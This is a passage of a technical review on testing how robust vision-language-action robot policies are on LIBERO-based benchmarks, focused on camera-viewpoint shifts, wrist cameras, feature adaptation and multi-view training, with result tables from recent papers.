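$$r_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}[f(s)] \qquad\qquad s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in S} f(s)$$

A tester can sample scenes from a stated distribution $D$ to estimate $r_D$, the failure rate under that distribution, or search the permitted set $S$ for the worst scene, $s^{*}$.

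Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched LIBERO scenes with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws ten settings from a bell-shaped distribution, such as ten rotations of an object, and runs the policy with each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that did the most harm, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The measure of harm is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(A^{i}_{\text{clean}}, A^{i}_{\text{changed}}\right) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}$$

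The first term grows as the policy's actions diverge from its actions in the unchanged scene. An expert would also act differently if the object were turned, so divergence alone is weak evidence of a problem. The second term therefore adds a large bonus $\lambda$ whenever the task fails.

The paper also reports results for random settings, which makes the difference between the two methods easy to see. These are π0.5's failure rates (%), averaged over the four LIBERO suites:

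| Change | Unchanged scenes | Random settings | Settings found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects | 4 | 35 | 86 |
| Light | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Picture on the tabletop | 4 | 12 | 46 |

The 86% failure rate shows that some rotations make π0.5 fail almost every time, but not how common those rotations are. On LIBERO-Spatial, the search reached a failure rate of 98%. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues made the final distribution ten times wider, the rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations, so the search had found a small region of very bad settings. Even the 35% failure rate for random rotations depends on the chosen distribution, which lets objects take any orientation, although cups in most kitchens usually stand upright.

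The feasibility check matters more when a search algorithm selects the scenes, because selecting for failure will also produce impossible scenes if the permitted range includes any. For example, the gripper may be unable to handle an upside-down bowl. The main text of *Eva-VLA* describes no planner check on the rotated scenes, so some of the 86% may reflect scenes that no policy could solve.

Failures can be rare and clustered, so a random sample of scenes may miss them. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for searching for failures, and proposes a milder form of search. After each test, the method trains a small model to predict which scenes will cause failures, then chooses the next scene for both its predicted chance of failure and its distance from scenes already tested. With this method, the measured success rate of GR00T-N1.6, an NVIDIA model, dropped from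 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the choice of scenes differed, so neither figure means much without a description of how the scenes were chosen.

LIBERO-Plus falls between the two methods. Its scenes started as a broad sample, but removing the ones that most models solved raised the failure rates. Its scores are useful for comparing policies on the same scenes, but they don't estimate how often a policy would fail after a typical camera shift.

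The main figure reported for a scenario group should come from sampling. Search is better for finding new groups. When a search finds a rotation that makes the policy fail, the tester can check that the scene is solvable and then vary the angle in small steps to see where the failures begin.

### Choosing the simulator

All the common simulators are programmable, so a tester could vary almost anything with enough effort. The simulators differ mainly in what other people have already built for them.

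| Simulator | What existing tests vary |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | Objects and layout, textures, friction, light, camera pose, image noise, the arm's starting pose, moving objects and hands, limits on contact force |
| ManiSkill2 | Type, position and orientation of the target and other objects, number of extra objects, brightness, camera position and orientation |
| RoboTwin | Hazards, clutter, clearances, force limits, required order of steps, wording, rendered images, five robot types |

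*GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robot policies, notes that LIBERO runs on robosuite and the MuJoCo physics engine. The ManiSkill2 row describes VLATest, and the RoboTwin row describes ForesightSafety-VLA, whose 66 base scenes reuse RoboTwin's existing objects and tasks. In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator, scripts can control object poses, materials, lights and cameras. It also includes tools for animating human figures.

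The policy's training data usually matters more than these features. The models in VLATest were trained on data from real robots, so the simulated images were already a change from their training conditions. RT-1 scored 92% in its developers' own tests but picked up the object in 34% of the VLATest scenes. The tasks differed, so the rendering may not explain the whole gap, but a low starting score leaves little room to measure the effect of other changes.

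Fine-tuning a policy on demonstrations from the test simulator avoids that problem, but NVIDIA objects, in a blog post about its RoboLab benchmark, that a high score in such a test shows only that the model has memorised the setup. This objection matters less for a group of scenarios, because the tester measures how far the success rate falls from the unchanged control. LIBERO is therefore the practical choice for most current VLA models, though the result describes the version fine-tuned on LIBERO and may not apply to the same model trained for a real robot.

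## How far can the camera move before a policy fails, and why does it fail?

The VLA model π0.5 usually tolerates the third-person camera moving by up to 5 cm and turning by up to 5° if it also has a wrist camera. With shifts of up to 10 cm and 10°, its success rate falls by roughly 14 to 17 percentage points. Without the wrist camera, turns of 2° to 10° halved its success rate in one set of tests. There is good evidence that policies depend too heavily on the third-person view, and that moving the camera disturbs the visual features inside the network. Some researchers also blame the coordinate frame in which policies express their actions, but the evidence for that is weaker.

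### How far the scene moves in the image

In the pinhole model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of it appears $u$ pixels from the centre of the image:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

Here $W$ is the image width in pixels, $\alpha$ is the field of view and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. For a 256-pixel image with a 45° field of view, $f$ is $128/\tan 22.5°$, or about 309 pixels.

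Suppose the soup can sits on the camera's axis, 1 m away, and a knock turns the camera 5° to the side (a yaw). The can moves by $309 \times \tan 5°$, or about 27 pixels, in the image. A policy that reads those pixels as if the camera had not turned will misplace the can by $\tan 5°$ times 1 m, or about 9 cm. The gripper on a Franka arm opens to roughly 8 cm, so it would miss the can. Even to grasp a very thin object, the hand can be at most 4 cm off centre, and this policy would exceed that after a turn of about 2.3°.

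Sliding the camera 5 cm sideways shifts an object 1 m away by 15 pixels in the image but an object 2 m away by only 8, whereas turning the camera shifts both by about the same amount. Software can therefore undo a turn without knowing how far away anything is, although it can't recover what leaves the frame, which is about a fifth of the picture for a 10° turn. To undo a slide, it needs the depth of every pixel.

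Moving the camera back to twice the distance halves $u$, so an object 20 cm from the axis appears where an object 10 cm from the axis used to. If the camera circles the table while pointing at its centre, the centre stays at the same point in the image but directions change. After a 75° orbit, an object 20 cm behind the centre appears roughly where an object 19 cm to one side used to.

The naive policy's success rate should collapse after the camera turns a few degrees. Testing this requires small camera shifts of known size, and the most widely used benchmark has few of them.

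### The camera scenes in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues move the third-person camera in three ways. They pull it back to between 1.01 and 2.00 times its normal distance, shift it 15° to 75° around a sphere centred on the scene, or turn it in place by 2° to 10°. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each type of movement. Its baseline is π0.5, fine-tuned on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations with the wrist image masked in both training and testing. This baseline succeeds in 91.1% of episodes with the camera in its normal position.

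| Camera change | Range | Scenes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.01 to 2.00 times | 313 | 1.1 |
| Position on a sphere | 15° to 75° | 992 | 13.2 |
| Orientation | 2° to 10° | 294 | 45.7 |

The overall camera score is 16.8%. It mostly reflects the changes of position, which make up 62% of the scenes.

The 1.1% for distance is surprising, because a more distant camera still looks at the table from the same direction. It also can't apply to the whole range, because at 1.01 times the normal distance, an object 20 cm from the axis moves by less than one pixel, which shouldn't make any policy fail. Most of the distance scenes must involve much larger changes. Fei and colleagues presumably removed many of the smallest shifts when they filtered out easy scenes. LIBERO-Plus is therefore good for comparing policies under large camera changes, but it can't show where failures begin.

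The benchmark's released evaluation code also has a flaw. It builds each instruction from the scene's file name, so the instruction given to the policy includes the camera settings. This made little difference to the public version of π0.5, which scored 62.5% with the released instructions and 63.8% with the original LIBERO ones. But a policy trained on instructions in this format could in principle get the camera's position from the text.

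### Small shifts of the camera and the robot

That comparison of instructions comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*. They also built LIBERO-PoseShift, a benchmark with much smaller shifts than LIBERO-Plus. It moves the third-person camera, the robot's base or both, at three levels:

- Level 1 moves either one by up to 2 cm. The camera turns by up to 3° about each axis, and the base turns by up to 3° on the floor.
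- Level 2 allows 5 cm, with turns of up to 5° for the camera and 8° for the base.
- Level 3 allows 10 cm, with turns of up to 10° for the camera and 15° for the base.

Every shift is at least half of the level's maximum distance, so the levels don't overlap in distance, but the turns can be any size from zero to the limit.

In the benchmark's 256-pixel images, sliding the camera 5 cm moves the target object by 15 pixels, which matches the calculation above. A 5° yaw moves it by 21 pixels, not the calculated 27. The difference could come from a wider lens or from a camera that looks down at the table and turns about a vertical axis.

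Li, Han and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations, with a wrist camera, and tested it on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long. The model succeeded in 84.5% of episodes when nothing had moved. The table gives its success rates (%) after each shift, from 200 episodes per cell.

| What moved | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 82.0 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Robot base | 84.5 | 80.0 | 63.0 |
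| Both | 87.5 | 73.5 | 44.5 |

The public version of π0.5 is stronger. When only the camera moved, it lost nothing at levels 1 and 2 and fell from 96.0% to 82.5% at level 3. Its developers randomly cropped and rotated the training images, which imitates small camera turns.

At level 2, the naive policy from the pinhole example could be off by 14 cm, but the camera shift barely affected either version of π0.5. So π0.5 doesn't simply convert pixel positions into locations. It may steer by the gap between the hand and the object, correct itself with the wrist camera as the hand gets close, or, as seems likely, do some of both.

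How far the camera can move also depends on how much precision the task requires. Li, Han and colleagues tested the same recipe on a real UR5e arm after moving the camera by about 7 cm and 4.5°. Success at putting a lemon in a basket fell from 95% to 80%, while success at sliding a slice of toast into a toaster fell from 90% to 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but a large difference is plausible because a lemon can be several centimetres off target and still land in the basket, whereas toast that far off would miss the slot.

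### Why a moved camera is not the same as a moved robot

Both kinds of shift change the position of the camera relative to the robot, which stays constant throughout the demonstrations. Li, Han and colleagues write this relation as

$$T_{bc} = \Delta T_b^{-1}\; T_{bc}^{0}\; \Delta T_c$$

Each $T$ is a rotation plus a translation. $T_{bc}^{0}$ is the camera's pose relative to the robot's base during the demonstrations, and $T_{bc}$ is its pose now. $\Delta T_c$ and $\Delta T_b$ are the movements of the camera and the base. Many combinations of these movements give the same $T_{bc}$, and the arm looks exactly the same in the image in all of them.

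For example, if the camera slides 10 cm to the right, the arm appears further to the left in the image. The arm appears in that same place if the robot slides 10 cm to the left instead. If the camera moved, the robot and the soup can are still in their usual places, so the hand should move as before. If the robot moved, the can is 10 cm further to its right, so the hand has to move 10 cm further in that direction. The table's position in the image distinguishes the two cases, because it shifts only if the camera moved.

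Li, Han and colleagues use this in a correction method called WACO. It finds $T_{bc}$ by comparing the arm in a depth image with the position that the joint angles imply. It finds the camera's own movement by comparing the table with an earlier picture of the empty workspace, then works out the base's movement from these two results. It redraws the image from the old viewpoint to correct for the camera's movement, and converts the robot's position readings and commands to correct for the base's.

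Correcting for the wrong cause can be worse than making no correction. When the base had moved at level 3, π0.5 succeeded 63.0% of the time without correction, 86.5% with WACO, and 56.0% with a version that treated every change as a camera movement. On the real arm's two most demanding tasks, a version that made the opposite mistake, treating a moved camera as a moved base, succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the uncorrected policy.

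LIBERO hides part of this problem because it gives the hand's position and the commands in room coordinates. When a tester moves the robot's base, the simulator still reports the hand's true position in the room, which a real robot couldn't determine from its joint readings alone. Li, Han and colleagues therefore make the simulated robot report the position that a real robot would infer from those readings. With this change, the public π0.5 lost 22.0 points when the base was moved at level 3, compared with 10.5 points in LIBERO's usual coordinates.

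About 6% of the level-3 base positions in the two suites failed the physical feasibility check, for instance because the robot overlapped with the furniture. Li, Han and colleagues left these positions in, so the level-3 scores for a moved base are slightly too low. Moving the camera doesn't cause this problem because the camera can't block the arm unless the tester gives it a solid body.

### Does the wrist camera make the difference?

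Moving the third-person camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Fei and colleagues, who trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. When the third-person camera was moved, this version scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the normal model. π0.5 also scored 16.8% in separate tests by Huang and colleagues.

The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT also differed somewhat in training. The normal version has a separate model fine-tuned for each suite, while Fei and colleagues trained the other version on all four suites together. This difference probably matters little here, because another model trained on all four suites, with a wrist camera, scored 57.9%.

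The wrist camera added only 1.8 points on unchanged scenes, so a developer who looked only at the standard benchmark could reasonably have left it out. It added 43 points once the other camera moved. But the version without a wrist camera did better when the arm started in an unusual pose, with 43.7% against 37.2%.

Fei and colleagues also replaced the third-person image with a black frame. Three models with a wrist camera still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their episodes. When both images were black, success was close to zero. The wrist view alone is enough for many LIBERO tasks, perhaps because the objects start in nearly the same places every time and the policy needs the wrist camera only for the last few centimetres.

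Huang and colleagues mask the wrist image because they wanted to measure how well the policy copes with an unfamiliar view, and the policy could otherwise rely on the wrist camera. For someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen, the score with both cameras is more relevant. Anyone who reports only one of the two scores should therefore specify which.

But a wrist camera doesn't guarantee success. π0 has one but did no better in the same tests than the version of OpenVLA-OFT without one, so the failures must have causes besides a missing view.

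### Are the visual features at fault?

A VLA model could fail after a camera shift because the image encoder produces unfamiliar features that the rest of the network can't use. It could also fail because the later layers can't produce the right actions, even when the encoder's output is fine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that the features are the main problem.

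They tested this by changing as little as possible. Their method, Feature Token Modulation, leaves all of π0.5's weights alone and adjusts only the features that come out of its image encoder:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

$F$ holds a vector of 2,048 features for each image patch. The method multiplies each feature by a learned factor from $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant from $\beta$, using the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for every patch. Learning these roughly 4,000 numbers requires one demonstration of each task recorded from the new viewpoint.

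The success rate from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the image encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%. Fine-tuning 467 million parameters across the model reached 90.3%, so also changing the later layers brought no gain.

This effect depends on where the adjustment happens, not only on the new demonstrations. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used the demonstrations to train extra input vectors instead, the average over four kinds of visual change fell to 75.1%, from 83.6% with no adaptation.

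The result is still slightly puzzling because Feature Token Modulation treats every patch alike, so it can't move the soup can back to its old place in the image. π0.5 may succeed anyway because its later layers already tolerate a displaced can once the features look familiar. Alternatively, the adjustment may weaken misleading features from the third-person image, so that the policy relies more on the wrist camera, which Li, Zhang and colleagues left on in all their simulated experiments. Repeating the test without the wrist camera would help show which explanation is right.

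Fixing the failure by adjusting the features also doesn't prove that the features caused it, since a change in one part of a network can compensate for a weakness in another. A more direct test would freeze the image encoder and adapt only the later layers. If success stayed low, Li, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

Li, Han and colleagues used WACO to redraw the LIBERO-Plus images from the original viewpoint, which raised the public π0.5's camera score from 62.5% to 89.4% with no new demonstrations or further training. The method needs a depth image and a short scan of the empty scene. The network's weights were the same in both tests, so most of the failures must have come from the changed viewpoint rather than from an inability to perform the motion.

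*Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?*, a post on Menlo's forum, describes a small experiment on image features. It used 18 photographs of a two-armed robot's table, showing three arrangements of the same objects, each from six camera positions. The experimenters passed the photographs through four image encoders that are common in VLA models or their relatives, and compared the features patch by patch. Moving the camera changed the features 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as rearranging the objects did.

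Part of that is inevitable, because moving the camera changes what nearly every patch shows, while moving four objects changes only the patches near them, as a reply in the thread points out. *Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?* also reports a more informative measurement, which finds the most similar patch in any other photograph for each patch. A photograph from the same camera with a different arrangement contained about 15% of the matches, compared with about 9% for a photograph of the same arrangement from another camera. Chance would give 5.9%. The encoders therefore recognise the objects from a new angle, but they also record a lot about the angle, and training with a fixed camera doesn't teach a policy to ignore that information.

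### Do actions need a different coordinate frame?

Most VLA models predict the hand's movement in a fixed frame, with axes tied to the room or the robot's base. Yang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that this makes policies fragile, because similar actions can have different coordinates in such a frame. For example, opening a drawer means pulling it straight out, but the direction of that pull in the room depends on which way the drawer faces.

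Their model, MCF-Proto, first predicts a rotation $R_t$ from the current observation, which defines a local frame. It then builds the movement in that frame by mixing a few learned patterns, and rotates the result back:

$$\Delta x_t = R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$$

On LIBERO-Plus, MCF-Proto scored 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose, about 10 and 29 points ahead of OpenVLA-OFT.

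The argument makes sense for new starting poses, where the hand has to move in a different direction, but less sense for a moved camera, where the network only has to output the same action for a different image. A local frame might help if predicting it made the network attend more to the scene's geometry, but that isn't the explanation Yang and colleagues give.

MCF-Proto beat OpenVLA-OFT by 10 points with a moved camera and by 12.5 points under altered lighting. The direction of the light has nothing to do with the frame of the actions, so other differences between the two models probably contributed to both leads.

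Some developers express the commands in the camera's own frame instead. An object to the left of the hand in the image then always calls for a leftward command, wherever the camera stands. The robot still has to convert that command into its own coordinates, which requires the camera's current pose. If something knocks the camera and nobody notices, the robot converts the command using an outdated pose.

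### What these explanations leave open

None of this explains why π0-FAST scored 66.4% with a moved camera when π0 scored 15.8%. They are closely related models from the same company, and both have a wrist camera. They differ mainly in how they produce actions. π0 generates continuous commands with a small additional network, while π0-FAST compresses each action chunk into a short series of tokens and predicts them one after another. If unfamiliar visual features were the whole problem, both models' scores would probably fall by about the same amount.

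The gap between π0 and π0-FAST may be partly due to a problem with one test, because the later rerun of π0 mentioned above brought its camera score close to that of π0-FAST. If the rerun is right, it leaves little difference between the two ways of producing actions to explain. But it would also mean that some difference in the saved model or the test set-up changed π0's score more than the wrist camera changed OpenVLA-OFT's, and nobody has said what that difference was.

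From the new viewpoints in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 90.0% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial and 81.7% on LIBERO-Goal, but only 15.7% on LIBERO-Object and 13.7% on LIBERO-Long. Its average of 50.3% is far from its result on any of the four suites. Long tasks offer more chances to fail, which may explain the low score on LIBERO-Long but not the one on LIBERO-Object, which has some of the simplest tasks in the benchmark. The suites differ in their scenes and in the position of the original camera, so the same camera shift may lower success more in some than in others.

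### A scenario group for the camera

A good camera test should show where failures begin and help distinguish between the explanations. The following tests would do both for a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO. They use a few tasks from each suite, because of the large differences just described, and start every episode from a saved state. The levels assume the camera from the pinhole example, 1 m from the target.

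| Camera change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide sideways | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Turn sideways | 2.9° | 5.7° | 11.3° |
| Orbit around the table | 15° | 30° | 60° |
| Distance | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |

With the unchanged camera as a control, this makes 13 settings. At each level, the slides and turns move the target by the same number of pixels (15, 31 and 62). If a policy fails equally often with both, the displacement in the image is probably the cause. If it succeeds with the turns but fails with the slides, the changed perspective is a more likely cause.

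The lowest levels may not be out of distribution if the policy's developers cropped and rotated the training images, because those changes resemble a small camera turn. The report should therefore describe any such processing. The tester should also give the policy the original instruction, without any camera settings in it.

To check visibility, the tester can replay a successful demonstration, render it from the moved camera, and use the simulator's labels to see which pixels belong to which object. A scene stays in the group only if the target, the destination and the gripper remain visible whenever the task requires them, for example with at least 90% of each object inside the frame and nothing new in front of it.

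At the largest slide, everything in the image moves by 62 pixels, which pushes any object more than 21 cm from the axis on that side out of view, so a basket there would fail the check. At twice the distance, a 7 cm wide can is only about 11 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. After resizing to the 224 pixels that many VLA models use, it is narrower than one 14-pixel patch. The tester can keep such scenes but should report the object's size in pixels, because a failure there may be due to poor resolution.

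To test the effect of the wrist camera, the tester fine-tunes two versions of the policy on the same demonstrations, one with both cameras and one with only the third-person camera. The second version is needed because a blacked-out wrist image, though simpler to produce, would itself be out of distribution for a policy trained with both cameras. The tester runs a separate control for each version under unchanged conditions, then compares how far each version's success rate falls from its control.

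The version with both cameras should also run once with a black third-person image, to show how much the policy can do with the wrist camera alone. If the policy succeeds less often with a moved third-person camera than with a black image, the unfamiliar view is misleading it.

Success rates alone can miss changes in behaviour. In a follow-up experiment reported on the Menlo forum, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials when its third-person image was sampled more densely, but it took longer in nine of them. Testers should therefore also record the time to completion and the position of the hand when the gripper first closes. If the camera turns by 5.7°, a policy that still maps pixels to positions as it did before the turn should miss by about 10 cm, in a direction that testers can calculate in advance. Misses clustered around the predicted point would be strong evidence that the policy is using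 the old mapping. If the misses scatter in all directions, the policy probably can no longer locate the object at all.

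## Can training remove the dependence on the camera, and is the test then still out of distribution?

Training on varied camera views can remove most of the dependence on the camera, at least for cameras close to the ones used in training. Fei and colleagues used it to raise OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. But their training cameras were only 5° away from the test cameras, so the test was barely out of distribution for the new model. When researchers keep some camera positions out of training altogether, varied views still help, but they help less and not for every direction of camera movement.

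### What 20,000 extra recordings changed

Fei and colleagues made the extra recordings by replaying LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes. They collected 4,000 for each kind of change they included, except extra objects, which had 2,400.

Replaying the same commands from a new starting pose would take the hand to the wrong place, which may be why the new data contained no such poses. Success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so training for a moved camera helped little with the other of the two changes that lower success the most.

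The world action model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) shows the same pattern. With a moved camera, it scored 58.1% after fine-tuning on standard LIBERO and 95.4% after fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus training set. Its total across all seven kinds of change rose by only 5.3 points, from 86.7% to 92.0%. Camera scenes make up 16% of the benchmark, so the 37-point rise there is enough to account for the whole gain, and the other six kinds, taken together, didn't improve.

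In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they simulated faults in the robot's hardware. They tested nine VLA models with 500 episodes per condition. Training on visual changes didn't help with faults that leave the images unchanged, which should include noisy joint readings.

Even without special training, a policy can handle one kind of change well and another badly. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO that succeeds in 77.2% of scenes with a moved camera but 53.5% of those with altered light. OpenVLA-OFT shows the opposite pattern, succeeding in 56.4% of scenes with a moved camera and 88.7% of those with altered light.

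### Two views of the same moment

Huang and colleagues train π0.5 on pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras. To make each pair, they reset the simulator to a stored state from a LIBERO demonstration, then render it once from the normal camera and once from a moved one. The objects, instruction, robot state and demonstrated actions are identical in both. They make 338,575 pairs from 2,000 demonstrations.

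π0.5 turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and rate of the change. In training, the network receives a mixture $x_t = t\varepsilon + (1-t)a$ of noise $\varepsilon$ and the demonstrated chunk $a$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The correct velocity is $u = \varepsilon - a$. If the network predicts $v_0$ from the normal view and $v_p$ from the moved view, the loss is

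$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|v_0-u\|^2 + \|v_p-u\|^2\right) + \lambda\,\|v_p-v_0\|^2$$

The last part is an agreement term, which penalises the network for predicting different motions from the two views. It may look redundant, since both predictions already have the same target. To show what it adds, Huang and colleagues rewrite the loss using the average prediction $\bar v$ and half the difference between the two, $\delta$:

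$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar v - u\|^2 + (1+4c\lambda)\,\|\delta\|^2$$

The constant $c$ is 32/7 because their code averages the two parts of the loss over different numbers of action dimensions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficient of $\|\delta\|^2$ is about 2.8, compared with 1 without the agreement term. The term therefore nearly triples the penalty for letting the camera's position affect the action, without adding a new target.

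The table gives success rates (%) with the wrist image masked throughout. For the moved camera, Huang and colleagues ran each of LIBERO-Plus's camera scenes three times.

| Training | Normal camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO demonstrations | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus camera recordings | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Image pairs, no agreement term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Image pairs with agreement term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
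| Agreement term with mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the varied views, which add 63 points without any agreement term. The term adds another 7.4 points. That gain is consistent, since the worst of three training runs with the term scored 86.9%, while the best of three without it scored 80.7%.

In the last row, the agreement term compared predictions from two different moments, which pushes the network towards the same average motion everywhere. The collapse proves that the pairs have to match, as Huang and colleagues say, but harm was to be expected from forcing unrelated actions to agree. The comparison with no agreement term is therefore more informative.

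The 87.2% may be slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues compared values of $\lambda$ and image-processing methods by their scores on the same camera scenes. That alone probably doesn't explain a seven-point gap.

A bigger qualification is that they drew the training and test cameras from the same three kinds of movement and the same distribution of positions. They acknowledge this and ran a second experiment with part of each range missing from training. For azimuth (the direction around the table), distance and rotation, they removed one band of positions inside the range and another beyond its outer edge. For elevation, the pairs combined the normal height with a view 8° higher, and the test used 15°.

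Beyond the outer edge, the agreement term helped on azimuth, distance and rotation in both training runs, most of all on azimuth. It made the policy worse at the 15° elevation in both runs, and success with the normal camera also fell. A network has little to generalise from with only two heights, but that doesn't explain why the term did harm.

### The same method on a real robot

Huang and colleagues then filmed demonstrations on a real arm with three cameras at once, which gave three matching views of every moment. The robot had to put a battery in a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand. They tested the policies from the three training positions and from three held-out positions that never appeared in training. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials, or in 90 for the first row.

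| Camera position | No agreement term | With agreement term |
|---|---|---|
| Three training positions | 80 of 90 | 79 of 90 |
| Held out: further away | 20 | 24 |
| Held out: between two training cameras | 17 | 23 |
| Held out: higher, looking down more steeply | 11 | 20 |

The two policies perform about equally well with the camera at the training positions, but at the held-out positions their totals are 48 of 90 and 67 of 90. Testing only at the training positions would have missed the benefit of the agreement term.

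One held-out camera position was between two training cameras, yet the policy without the agreement term did worse there than from the more distant camera. With only three training views, the gaps between them can be wide enough to cause failures.

The largest gain was with the higher camera, although in the simulator the term had made results from a higher view worse. A gain of 9 in 30 is hard to explain by chance, even with so few trials, so the two set-ups probably differ in a way that affects the result, perhaps in how much the training cameras varied in height.

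The headphones were the hardest object. Even with the agreement term, the robot failed 16 of 30 trials from held-out positions, mostly while lining up the gripper with the thin headband. When the camera doesn't show the headband, no training method can supply the missing information.

Most existing datasets lack such pairs because their different views usually come from different episodes. *InfiNoVA* (2026) describes a way to generate images from new viewpoints instead. When the camera position was random, the success rate of a policy trained on one view fell by 88.5%, to an average of 7.5%. Training on generated views recovered about 57% of that loss, which works out to a success rate of roughly 40%.

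### Did a new view make the robot less safe?

In LIBERO-Safety, the π0.5 model that Cui and colleagues fine-tuned with randomised cameras succeeded about as often from a new view (60.7%) as in unchanged scenes (58.0%). The collision rate, the share of episodes in which the robot hit something it should avoid, rose from 2.7% to 4.7%.

The apparent 75% increase in collisions is hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues don't give the number of episodes for this test. Their usual five tasks, ten trials and three random seeds would make 150 episodes, or 4 collisions against 7. But the same results include a success rate of 60.3%, which is impossible with 150 episodes, since 90 successes would give 60.0% and 91 would give 60.7%. All the reported rates are possible with 300 episodes, which would mean 8 collisions against 14.

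Even on the larger count, the evidence is weak. If the camera made no difference, each of the 22 collisions would be equally likely to occur with either view, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would happen about 29% of the time. The new view may have made the robot less safe, but this experiment can't show it. The evidence is somewhat stronger for rearranged objects, where the collision rate rose to 6.3% (19 collisions in 300 episodes). That result is still borderline, and because it is the largest of six differences, it is more likely to be due to chance than if it were the only comparison.

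Cui and colleagues call the stable success rates "zero-shot generalization", which means success on something the training didn't cover. The term doesn't fit the camera result, because the cameras had varied in training too.

### What the score measures after such training

Once a benchmark's changes enter the training data, its score mostly measures interpolation, meaning how well a policy handles conditions between or very near its training examples. Fei and colleagues kept their exact test scenes out of training. But if a camera 1 m from the centre of the table circles it by 5°, an object 20 cm behind the centre shifts by only 4 or 5 pixels in a 256-pixel image. A policy that has seen the table from 5° away can therefore succeed without a general understanding of viewpoint.

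Interpolation is still worth measuring. If an installer will always mount the camera within a known range, success within that range is what matters. That result is misleading if a developer presents it as evidence about cameras the policy has never encountered. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) uses "robustness" for test cameras drawn from the training distribution and "generalization" for a broader set. On its cabinet-opening task, every policy did worse on the broader set.

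A policy fine-tuned only on images from LIBERO's fixed camera has still not seen any other viewpoint, unless its pretraining data covered it. The LIBERO-Plus camera score can therefore still be interpreted as it was in 2025, as long as readers know which policies had extra training.

### Keeping part of the test out of training

Testers can hold out a range of camera positions or a whole kind of camera movement from training, or at least disclose the training views.

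*Reading Geometric Anchors* (2026) tested policies on camera angles held out of training. The policies trained on elevations from −10° to 20° and azimuths from −20° to 0°, and the tests used an elevation of 30° and an azimuth of −30°, each 10° beyond the training range. The policies were more sensitive to elevation than to azimuth, and elevation was also the direction that caused problems in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

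Disclosing what data a model was trained on takes almost no effort. *ABot-M0* (2026) labels its LIBERO-Plus comparison to show that all the models were trained only on standard LIBERO. *Leap-VLA* compares its model with others trained that way, and *ZimaBlue* gives separate scores with and without the extra data. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) plots its training and test cameras in different colours, so readers can see how far apart they are.

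The table applies the three remedies to the main results above, counting only the fine-tuning data.

| Result with a moved camera | Range held out | Kind of movement held out | Training views disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leap-VLA* (77.2%) and *ZimaBlue* (58.1%), standard LIBERO only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fei and colleagues, extra recordings (92.8%) | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, full range (87.2%) | No | No | Yes |
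| Huang and colleagues, restricted range | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Reading Geometric Anchors* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues (60.7%) | Not stated | Not stated | In part |

None of the policies trained on varied cameras has been tested on a kind of camera movement that was absent from its training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 39,390 training recordings and reserves eight altered tasks for evaluation, but the same kinds of change can appear in both sets.

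LIBERO-Plus moves the camera in three ways, so it could be used for a stricter test. A developer could train three versions of a policy, each without one of the movements, and test each version on the movement left out of its training. The results are hard to predict because each movement changes the image differently. Developers could also test on camera vibration, which earlier benchmarks leave out, according to *RoboPRO* (2026), so training data from those benchmarks is unlikely to include it.

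## What happens when the robot must use a tool of unfamiliar shape?

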